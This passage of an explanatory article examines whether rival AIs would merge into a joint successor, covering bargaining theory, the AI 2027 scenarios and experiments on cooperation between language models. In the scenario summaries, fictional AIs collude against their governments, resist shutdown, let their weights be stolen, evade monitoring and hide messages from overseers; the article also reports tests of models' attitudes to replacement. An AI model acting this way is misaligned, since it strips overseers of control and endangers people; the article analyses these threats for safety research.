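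In Dai's original proposal, the joint AI would average its founders' beliefs as well as their utilities. Dai's follow-up showed why this fails. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and value it at only 1.35, so it would try neither. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge. A successor that followed Critch's rule would judge each guess by the beliefs of the founder that stood to gain from it, and would try both.

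According to Peitler and Schlag, the economist Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that a group whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes cannot, in general, satisfy the Pareto condition and still act like a single agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function. Critch's rule keeps the Pareto condition, so a group that follows it does not act like a single ordinary agent. The rule assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. An AI that thought its rival was better informed would revise its own beliefs. Critch suggests that it might instead give up some of its weight in exchange for the information.

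*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes a related difficulty for founders that differ in patience. Suppose A values a benefit 10% less for every year it has to wait, and B only 1% less. If they merge with equal weights, the joint plan gives A only 13% of the say over what happens in year 20. A joint AI that forgot when the merger took place would give A half of the say again when it reached year 20, and abandon the original plan. To act consistently, it has to remember its own history, so it can't rely on a fixed rule that looks only at the present state of the world.

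### When the stronger AI would rather fight

If a war would destroy little, the two AIs save little by avoiding it, so the stronger one gains almost nothing from a deal. The table below uses the earlier calculation and gives all amounts as fractions of the pre-war total.

| A's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | A expects from war | B expects from war | B's share if they split the saving equally |
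|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 95% | 2% | 0.931 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

An AI with only a 5% chance of winning a war can still get 14% of the resources if the war would use up a lot of them, and about twice that if it can destroy half of them while losing. Its power to do damage matters more than its chance of victory. This could encourage weak AIs to build weapons only to get a better deal. Slepnev thought they would not need to, because the negotiators would already consider what each side could build and give more weight to a dangerous opponent. That works only if both sides agree on what the weaker one is capable of.

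Merging involves losses too. The AIs have to reveal secrets, build the successor and spend time on inspections during which a third party might overtake them. If these losses come to 1% of all resources and war would destroy 2%, some merger terms would still leave both AIs better off than war. In the last row of the table, war would destroy only 0.1%, so A does better by attacking.

A long lead could put an AI in that position. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of conquest, the lead raises the leader's chance of winning. It would also keep the leader's losses small, because an unprepared victim can do little damage. Two AIs that became powerful within days of each other would have much more reason to merge.

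A trailing AI should seek a deal early, while it can still do harm, but a leader that expects its advantage to grow would rather wait. A merger can therefore avert a preventive war only if both sides can build and check a joint successor before the balance of power shifts too far.

Conquest and merger would both produce a singleton if no other power could threaten the result. After a conquest, the loser's goals would count for nothing, but after the merger in the worked example, B's goals would keep a weight of about a third. Bostrom argues similarly that, among human groups, a singleton formed before anyone has a decisive advantage could share the benefits more fairly than one imposed by a winner. He also thinks a singleton might be permanently stable, in which case the weights set in a single negotiation could hold indefinitely.

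Bostrom's main evidence that a singleton will form is that human beings have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. Many of those units grew by conquest, and none could inspect its partner's intentions as two AIs might, so the trend is weak evidence about whether AIs would merge peacefully. Dai's argument adds a reason to expect a singleton even if no AI ever gains a decisive lead, because it implies that a balance of power between equally strong AIs would end in a merger.

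### What easy mergers would mean for people

The economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retired people have few skills to sell, but they can live comfortably if the inhabitants obey the law and respect property. Hanson hoped that robots would use the same laws with people as they used to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so people could not count on those laws to protect them.

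Dai also concluded that corrigible AIs, which people can shut down or modify, would be excluded from mergers and might lose ground to AIs that nobody controlled. If the American government could rewrite its AI whenever it liked, for example, a Chinese AI with goals of its own would be foolish to merge with it, because Washington could later rewrite the joint successor too. Developers who kept their systems under control would therefore be at a disadvantage, but only if merging brings large benefits that ordinary agreements do not, which nobody has been able to measure.

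Corrigible AIs could still combine if their owners wanted them to. Critch and Russell did their work with this in mind, hoping that two countries would prefer a jointly owned AI to a race to build separate ones. The same equations apply whether the founders are governments or AIs. For governments, the weights would determine how far a shared system served each country. A government confident in its own forecasts might accept a lower starting weight in return for more influence if those forecasts proved correct.

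## Scenarios in which American and Chinese AIs make a deal

Novelists and forecasters have imagined rival national AIs making deals, usually without their governments' consent. In the best-known recent story, an American and a Chinese system negotiate in secret and design a joint successor. These stories are thought experiments, most useful for working out what a deal would require. Few of those requirements had been met by December 2026.

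### Colossus

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, is an early example. The American president gives a supercomputer control of the country's nuclear missiles. The computer, Colossus, discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and insists on a link to it. The two soon communicate in a language that no human can follow. When the governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it, and then rule the world as one system.

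Jones's computers have little to negotiate, because both are defence systems. Two AIs with conflicting goals would have to agree on terms and find a way to enforce them.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most influential description of such a deal is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a forecast in story form from the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, had popularised the "values handshake" seven years earlier, so the story is not independent support for the theory that AIs would merge.

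A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, helped by a stolen OpenBrain model, is about two months behind. In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Chinese leaders offer large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning.

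Early in 2028, DeepCent's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's leaders that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build robot factories and arm themselves.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace settlement in which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both and look after both nations. The governments accept. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

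### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and start again with AIs that reason in readable English. The government sells OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. By April 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what the committee wants.

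DeepCent-2 is misaligned in this ending too, and weaker than Safer-4. In July it secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that it could hide this confession behind euphemisms in its public writing, so that it could deny everything to its own government. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to their power, and Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 is also willing to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources.

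Safer-4 reports its whole conversation with DeepCent-2 to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty that the two AIs wrote as cover. American officials could try to expose DeepCent-2 by repeating the story under a lie detector, but Chinese leaders would not trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. In 2030 a bloodless coup ends Communist Party rule.

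### How Consensus-1 enforces the deal

In the race ending, Consensus-1 pursues a mixture of the American and Chinese AIs' goals, which makes it a full merger. In the slowdown ending, its overriding task is to enforce a treaty and the American AI goes on developing, so it is closer to an enforcement body set up jointly by two states.

Either way, both countries gradually replace their old chips with ones that run Consensus-1. The new chips help deter each side from breaking the deal. Suppose each side has 100 chips, strength is proportional to the number of chips, and one side breaks the deal after replacing 30. Its 70 old chips would then face its own 30 new chips and all 100 of its rival's, or 130 in total.

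This works less well between unequal partners. If America had 500 chips and China 100, as in the slowdown ending, America could break the deal at the same point and still lead by 350 chips to 250. China would be safe only once America had replaced more than 40% of its chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips first, which would shorten the dangerous period.

### An American AI that lets itself be stolen

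The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from similar premises. The main changes are that three American companies are within a month of each other and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

In September 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned. Agent-4 could copy its weights out of the data centre and escape, but it would then have few chips, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead, it uses its role in running OpenBrain's cyber defences to let the next Chinese theft succeed.

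DeepCent's engineers give the stolen weights to their own AI, Deep-1, and tell it to learn what it can. Deep-1 is misaligned too. It starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades DeepCent's monitoring and talks to them. The two AIs form something like a corporate merger, in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout DeepCent's research. Each keeps its own goals and would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so they cooperate.

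Deep-1 is a retrained copy of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model that China stole. The first alliance between an American and a Chinese AI is therefore between closely related models, which may make it easier to reach than a deal between models developed independently.

In late October the American president orders Agent-4 shut down, after Elara-3, an aligned AI from a competing company, helps test it. Chinese officials also freeze their copies of Agent-4, but by then it has improved Deep-1 so much that DeepCent renames the improved model Deep-2. Agent-4 has also smuggled its weights to computers around the world. In November it publishes the weights and offers to help governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, and Agent-4 gains control of many of their weapons.

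In December, Iran attacks an American data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and most of that chance depended on setting humans against each other. They contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 and its human allies the remaining 25%.

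Elara-3 accepts and informs the White House, which approves. The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both this secret bargain and a public arms-control treaty. Governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power until the new chips are ready.

### Why the aligned AI settles for a quarter

Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but Elara-3 gets only a quarter in the deal, for two reasons. War would kill people, and Elara-3 cares about that while its opponents don't. Elara-3 is also as cautious as the humans it represents and would take a modest share for certain over the risk of losing everything, whereas Agent-4 and Deep-2 would risk annihilation for a chance at whole galaxies.

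A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much this could matter. Suppose that the American side would win a war with 80% probability, and that it values a share *x* of space at *x*^0.1. A quarter of space is then worth 87% as much as all of it. War is worth 0.8 to the American side, so it would accept any share above about 11%. Treat the other two AIs as one party that values every galaxy equally, so that war is worth 0.2 to them. Nash's bargaining rule picks the share that maximises

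(*x*^0.1 − 0.8)(0.8 − *x*),

which is about 37%. If the deaths in a war would make even victory worth a tenth less, 0.72 replaces the 0.8 in the first bracket, and the American share falls to about 28%.

An AI that cares about people is therefore easier to extort. Safer-4 does much better in *AI 2027*, where the two AIs divide space based on power alone. Nobody knows which scenario is more realistic, but the 2026 version at least accounts for the very different attitudes the two sides would have to war.

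### How the assumptions compare with 2026

These deals depend on at least one AI that would betray its own government. There is no clear public case of a frontier model in either country pursuing a long-term plan of its own. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, but there is no sign that they were trying to gain power.

The AIs also need to communicate without their owners reading their messages. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did pass users' requests to Claude, text has already travelled between American and Chinese systems, but the companies on both sides could read it.

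Enforcement is much further off. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a company's rules can also make it follow a treaty, but nobody can reliably do the first. Even in the 2026 scenario, the AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 will keep their bargain.

The deals in these stories happen between 2027 and 2029, so events cannot yet confirm or refute them. Some of *AI 2027*'s earlier forecasts are easier to check.

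| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They are roughly six to nine months behind |
| China starts to merge its AI developers into one project in mid-2026 | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba still compete |
| DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain in early 2027 | ChinaTalk estimates that top American laboratories have 16 times as much as Chinese ones |
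| China steals a frontier model's weights in February 2027 | No confirmed theft, but American agencies allege distillation on a huge scale |

*AI 2027* forecast model quality well, but the computing gap between the United States and China is much larger than in the scenario. A Chinese AI would therefore have less to bargain with, at least until it controlled weapons. In the scenario, a frightened Chinese leadership begs for a slowdown, whereas in reality Amodei proposed one and the Chinese government dismissed it. Trump refused for almost the same reason as the fictional president.

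The 2026 scenario included an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian drones did hit Amazon's data centres there later that year. But the real attacks came when Iran was already at war with the United States, whereas the fictional one was an attempt to slow down AI.

### Objections to the deals

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen agrees that two AIs could gain from cooperating but doubts they could manage it. A weaker AI could not easily tell whether a much stronger partner was deceiving it about their successor's design. The work might also take so long that humans noticed or a more capable AI overtook both partners. An AI's values are spread throughout its network, and Gatlen estimates a 90% chance, roughly, that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately. Gatlen describes such estimates as intuition.

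Gatlen suggests a lottery instead. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10% chance of DeepCent's AI winning. The AIs could agree to delete one of themselves at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that its rival does, which would double each one's chance of survival. But Gatlen admits that this needs enforcement too, since the loser might not delete itself and no stronger third party exists to force it to.

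The difficulty of extracting values is a stronger objection to the "race" ending than to the other scenarios, because a Consensus-1 that only enforces a treaty needs the terms of the treaty, not a blend of its makers' goals. The verification problem applies to all the scenarios.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog found other gaps in the 2026 scenario. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 must prove to Elara-3 that they have dangerous weapons while hiding those weapons from everyone else. The same reader asked why other governments would sign a treaty without knowing how it would work, or why the United States was giving up its advantage. Another thought that countries would fight over chip factories, which the scenario largely ignores.

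Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the 2026 scenario's events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have followed. But he takes the treaty seriously because similar sequences of events often occur in the group's role-playing tabletop exercises. Those exercises are weak evidence about AIs, since the players bring their own ideas about what an AI would do.

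### How much a scenario can establish

Writing a detailed story can reveal steps missing from an abstract argument. Dai, for example, says little in his theory about who would guard the old data centres while a joint successor took over. After working through such details, the 2026 scenario's author placed more importance on chips that can prove what they are running.

Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a plot needs eight steps and each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole plot has only about a 17% chance. The chance of any deal could be higher, because AIs might reach one by another route. *AI 2027* lists "war, a deal, or effective surrender" as the possible ends of a race to superintelligence, but we cannot learn from a scenario how likely each is.

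These three endings are also not separate findings, because the 2026 scenario takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its author first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author was unsure whether this revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination. The author also chose the version in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to model than a world war.

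Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They recommend neither of their two endings. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, wanted superintelligence to arrive over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The plan he was promoting calls on the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", which people would have to negotiate before AIs could do it for them.

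## What could stop a merger, and what tests of present models show

Two AIs that would both gain from a merger might still fail to merge, mainly because neither could be sure what it was joining. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models from competing developers struck deals easily and cooperated well when the experimenters enforced the rules. In one-off games without enforcement, the newer models nearly always acted selfishly. None of these experiments required models to build and check a joint successor.

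### AIs without a utility function

Dai's original proposal averages two utility functions, so each AI needs to have one. Present-day models contain no utility function that an engineer could copy out and average. Training gives them preferences of a sort, but these are spread over billions of weights, and averaging the weights of two unrelated models produces nonsense. People also have no utility function that could be copied out and averaged, although economists describe them as maximising utility.

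Dai has given two replies. The first is that an AI might find the parts of its own network that evaluate outcomes, even if it couldn't write them down as a formula. A successor could then include those parts from both original AIs and act on a weighted average of their evaluations. The second is that if those parts are too entangled with the rest of the network, the AIs can still negotiate over what a successor should value and build it together. Dai compares this to two people raising a child, but expects the process to take far fewer resources and work better for AIs.

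Building a successor together seems more realistic than transplanting parts, because developers already write down how a model should behave and train it accordingly. Two AIs could agree on such a description and train their successor to follow it. But like developers, they would have difficulty telling whether training had produced the intended goals. AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would have less to write down and check, so Dai worries that merging would favour them over AIs with anything like human values.

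### Checking the successor

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that AIs like today's could vet each other by reading source code before a deal, as writers on AI safety used to imagine. Today's systems are as opaque as brains, and biologists who have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* still can't explain most of its behaviour. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the map doesn't show how strong the connections are, whereas an AI that had its rival's weights could run the rival and watch it. Leskelä adds that humans could turn out to be better than AIs at trusting each other, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups. Two AIs from different developers might have much less in common.

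Advanced AIs might redesign themselves to be readable if that won them better deals. But an AI could first set a trap somewhere else, then make itself readable and pass inspection.

Dai's proposal avoids part of this problem, because the AIs inspect only the successor. If the successor is trained, they would have to agree on the code, data and chips, and monitor every step. The data would be hard to vet, because even lists of numbers can carry a hidden preference, as in the owl experiments. A founder that supplied both the base model and some of the data might slip in its own preferences. Starting from a new base model should reduce this risk.

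How sure each AI needs to be depends on its alternative. Suppose a rigged successor would leave the cheated side with nothing. An AI that expects *w* from war and *s* from an honest merger should go ahead only if it puts the chance of rigging below

1 − *w*/*s*.

In the example split, where A had a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, A could accept a 15% risk that the successor was rigged, and B could accept a 29% risk. If A had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, A could accept a risk of about 1%, so an AI confident of winning with little destruction would want an almost perfect inspection.

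### Finding someone to trust

Leskelä suggests that the last two AIs could build the trusted third party that Dai feared they would lack. This third party would have far more computing power than either of them and no goals of its own, and both would watch its construction. Its only job would be to tell each side whether the other's promises were sincere, judging mostly from an AI's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

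Such an arbitrator would need a lot of resources, because it would have to grow along with the AIs it judged. With the split in the worked example, war would become the better option if the arbitrator used more than a fifth of all resources. Leskelä thinks the AIs might need it only until they had made their most valuable agreements.

If two AIs can build an arbitrator that neither has rigged, they could presumably build a joint successor in the same way, so the proposal mostly moves Dai's problem from the successor to the arbitrator. It does lower the stakes a little, because a rigged arbitrator could lie to one side but, unlike a rigged successor, would not already own everything.

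AIs might also vouch for each other. If A can read B because they share components, and B has dealt with C for years, then A and C can make agreements through B. This would help in a world with many AIs, such as one where American products run on Chinese open weights. It would not work in Dai's case, where only two AIs are left.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* describes existing tools that use cryptography to enforce agreements between programs, for example by locking up digital money until both sides have done what they promised. But these tools can't verify what happens inside a data centre. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates a similar problem with two robots that read each other's programs and then each press a button. Even a perfect reading of a robot's program doesn't prove that its finger will do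 what the program tells it to. Chips that could prove what they were running would partly solve this problem.

A good reputation would be weak evidence that an AI would honor a merger agreement. Leskelä points out that an AI planning an eventual betrayal would keep its word while the stakes were low. A merger would be the largest and last deal between the two AIs, so neither would have to worry about its reputation afterwards.

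### Bluff, threats and rival commitments

AIs that could check a successor would still have to agree on its goals. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargaining between AIs and people is especially likely to fail, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AIs might have the same trouble with each other.

Clifton cites the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who showed that when states keep their strength secret, a settlement that no side would ever reject exists only if war is destructive enough. Such a settlement has to satisfy each side even when that side is as strong as it could be. Suppose A might have a secret weapon that would give it an 80% chance of victory, and B might have one that would give it 50%. If war destroys a fifth of everything, A could expect up to 64% of the original total from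 fighting and B up to 40%. No settlement can guarantee both sides that much, because the shares add up to 104%. If war destroys 30%, the shares fall to 56% and 35%, and a settlement that neither side would ever reject exists.

The two sides could instead feed their secrets into a simulator they both trusted and divide the world according to the outcome of a simulated war. But a side that would win nine real wars in ten could lose the simulated one, and it would then be tempted to fight anyway. The simulator therefore helps only if the losing side cannot go back on the result, for example because a joint successor already holds its weapons.

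AIs might also race to commit themselves. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does and they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. An AI could likewise announce that it has irrevocably arranged to fight unless it gets 90% of everything. With Clifton's numbers and no way to coordinate, the equilibrium is for each side to commit itself 10% of the time. This gives a 1% chance of a crash, which is a high risk if the crash is a war between superintelligences.

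Clifton proposes a more careful commitment, in which an AI promises to fight only if its rival refuses a reasonable split. This works if both sides mean the same thing by "reasonable". Suppose A thinks each side's share should equal its chance of winning and commits to getting 70%, while B thinks the two sides should divide the savings from peace equally and commits to getting 34%. Their demands add up to 104%, so they go to war. Clifton therefore suggests that AIs commit to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns making offers, instead of a single figure.

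An AI that cares about people is easy to threaten, as in the scenario where it settled for a quarter of the universe. Clifton describes a possible defence called a surrogate goal, proposed by Tobias Baumann. The AI gives itself a strong aversion to something harmless, such as the destruction of a certain pile of sand, and takes threats against the sand as seriously as threats against people. An extortionist will then threaten the sand instead, provided that this is slightly easier, and nobody gets hurt if it carries out the threat. But the extortionist has to believe that the AI really cares about the sand, so this defence also depends on AIs being able to tell what each other's goals are.

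Leskelä thinks opacity could make threatening harder than cooperating. Most ways of proving an intention need some effort from the other side, and the target of a threat can refuse to make that effort. The exception is a crude automatic device, such as a weapon that fires when a sensor trips. Anyone can understand it, and it suits threats much better than complicated contracts.

### Obedient AIs, and time to respond

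An American and a Chinese AI could merge only if both governments consented, unless the AIs had escaped control. Consent looks unlikely in 2026. American officials demanded a licence before any foreigner could even use Mythos, and Chinese leaders say that AI must stay under human control. The best counterargument is that governments might consent in stages. They could let their AIs draft a treaty, then let a jointly built system monitor compliance, and later put that system in charge of the chips it was monitoring. Nervous governments might find each step sensible, and they would not have to call any of them a merger.

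The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people would see a merger coming. He argues that present AIs can't merge at all and that the ability to coordinate grows gradually, so power should also concentrate gradually, and people could pull back once they noticed the harm. Barnett expects people to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, long before they can act as one. He also argues that laws and compromises usually survive even when some groups coordinate better than others, because working within the law generally takes fewer resources than fighting.

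Critics have answered that gradual growth could still end in a merger. It could also be fast if AIs did most of the research, and people might not notice it. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that AIs will pass their internal states directly to one another, which would carry far more information than words and be much harder for people to follow. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has been eager to slow down. Barnett's argument is strongest against the assumption that AIs will coordinate perfectly from the start. If he is right, some of the growth should already be measurable.

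### Models that read each other's programs

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they submit programs that can read each other. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects (acts selfishly) otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, because any change makes the opponent's program defect.

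This fails if the code has a single extra space. Analysing an unfamiliar program properly is much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three ignored it and played randomly.

Language models can often tell from a program's code whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when they hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

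Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each new match, a copy could read its opponent's previous program. Some copies were told to maximise their score without deception, some to deceive when that would help, and some just to maximise their score. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types spread. Readable code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over completely.

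Glass replaced the code with strategies written in ordinary English. Nine short documents described how a player would treat others, and Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and decided whether the first player would share a sum equally or keep it all. The strategy of sharing with anyone who would share in return scored best. The strategy that always kept everything came last, because only the unconditional giver shared with it. However, Glass had made cooperation attractive by making each extra unit of money worth less than the one before, so a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one.

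Openness between AIs isn't always good for people. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that programs cooperate more when they know more about each other, which could undermine arrangements in which one AI supervises another.

### Deals between models from different developers

The most useful experiment for the merger argument compares ways of enforcing cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had every possible combination of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play four games in which selfish choices hurt everyone. They told each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

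The researchers ran the games unmodified and then with extra rules. In some versions, the same players met repeatedly, or players met new partners and saw those partners' records. In others, players could agree on a contract that set payments for particular moves, or hand their decisions to a mediator, a program that moves on behalf of everyone who has delegated to it. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them.

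The table shows the models' results on a scale from 0% (everyone acts selfishly) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Rule added to the games | All pairings | After the better scorers spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Partners' records, with their own partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
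| Partners' records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Using a mediator is a little like merging, because the players hand their choices to a joint agent whose rules they have agreed on, and everyone does better. But the players in these experiments could trust the mediator completely, because the experimenters guaranteed that it would follow its rules. Rival AIs would have to supply that guarantee themselves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises when it suits them.

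Present models seem to reach deals easily. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained over supply contracts, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal, though the gains were very unequal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had five frontier models play both buyer and seller in 15,000 negotiations. The strong models did about equally well on cheap and expensive goods, while the weaker ones did better on expensive goods, where a wider range of prices suited both sides. AIs that would lose little by fighting would have only a narrow range of terms that suited both. Unlike a buyer and seller, AIs that merged would also have to live under the deal afterwards.

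Mixed groups have more trouble when everybody has to contribute. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups combining models from two developers could avert a shared danger only if their total contributions were large enough. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 succeeded every time, while groups of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B succeeded only 9% of the time. Qwen also did badly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (10%) but much better with Claude (73%). The success rate with Claude ranged from 23% when the group had one Claude to 100% when it had five. These results don't establish a national divide, because Qwen may contribute little whoever its partners are.

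How much AIs cooperate depends at least as much on their instructions as on who developed them, so a government that told its AI to be ruthless would probably get a ruthless AI. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had four models write strategies under different instructions. With cooperative or neutral instructions, the strategies cooperated with each other at least 88% of the time. With aggressive instructions, Claude's strategies never cooperated with one another, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's still did 41% of the time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that group welfare collapsed as the share of selfish strategies grew.

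### Whether models favour their own copies

If models favored copies of themselves, copies of one model might unite across borders. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested for such favoritism with a 20-round game. In each round, each of two players received 10 points and could put any number into a common pot. Every point in the pot returned 0.8 points to each player, so contributing a point left the giver 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half the games, Long and Teplica falsely told each model that it was playing against itself.

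The lie had a large effect, but the effect depended so heavily on the wording of the prompts that it would be a poor basis for an alliance. When both players were told to be selfish, the lie raised contributions by about 2 to 3 points per round. When both were told to put the common good first, it lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name and no longer asked for reasons. After these changes, the lie shifted contributions by at most 1.3 points, and among selfish pairs it made two models more generous and two less.

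Models can also have selfish reasons to cooperate with a copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar the other player was, and greater similarity could lead them to cooperate. The models mostly explained this by self-interest, and many reasoned that a similar player would make the same choice, so cooperating would in effect make both cooperate. With the payoffs from *CoopEval* (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the chance that both choose alike is above 75%. Two copies of one model might easily exceed that threshold, but an American and a Chinese model might not.

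A rival could exploit such feelings where they exist. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to prefer the name of whichever model they think they are at the time. A model that can be wrong about its own identity could also be wrong about which models are related to it.

A merger would be harder for AIs to accept than favouritism, because both founders have to shut down. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asked five models whether they would accept a replacement. Models that identified with their preferences approved of being replaced by an identical system 84% of the time and by an unrelated one 13% of the time. Approval of a joint successor would fall somewhere in between, since it would hold some of each founder's preferences. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a founder with that view of itself would care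 a great deal about how much weight its preferences had in the successor.

### From language models to superhuman AIs

All of these tests leave out the steps that make a merger difficult. The models had nothing of their own to lose, and the experimenters chose their goals and enforced the rules. No model had to inspect another's weights, and understanding a neural network is much harder than reading a short program. Several experiments also used small, cheap models, and newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested.

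The differences between older and newer models may be the best guide to how future AIs will behave. Without extra rules, the 2024 model GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the *CoopEval* games, while the newer models almost always defected. With a mediator, the newer models did far better than GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Flash got about 86% of the way to full cooperation, compared with 24% for GPT-4o. More capable models thus seem to cooperate where an agreement is enforceable and defect where it isn't. If that continues, superhuman AIs would merge or keep treaties only if they could solve the verification problem, and friendly behaviour in today's models would be weak evidence that they could.

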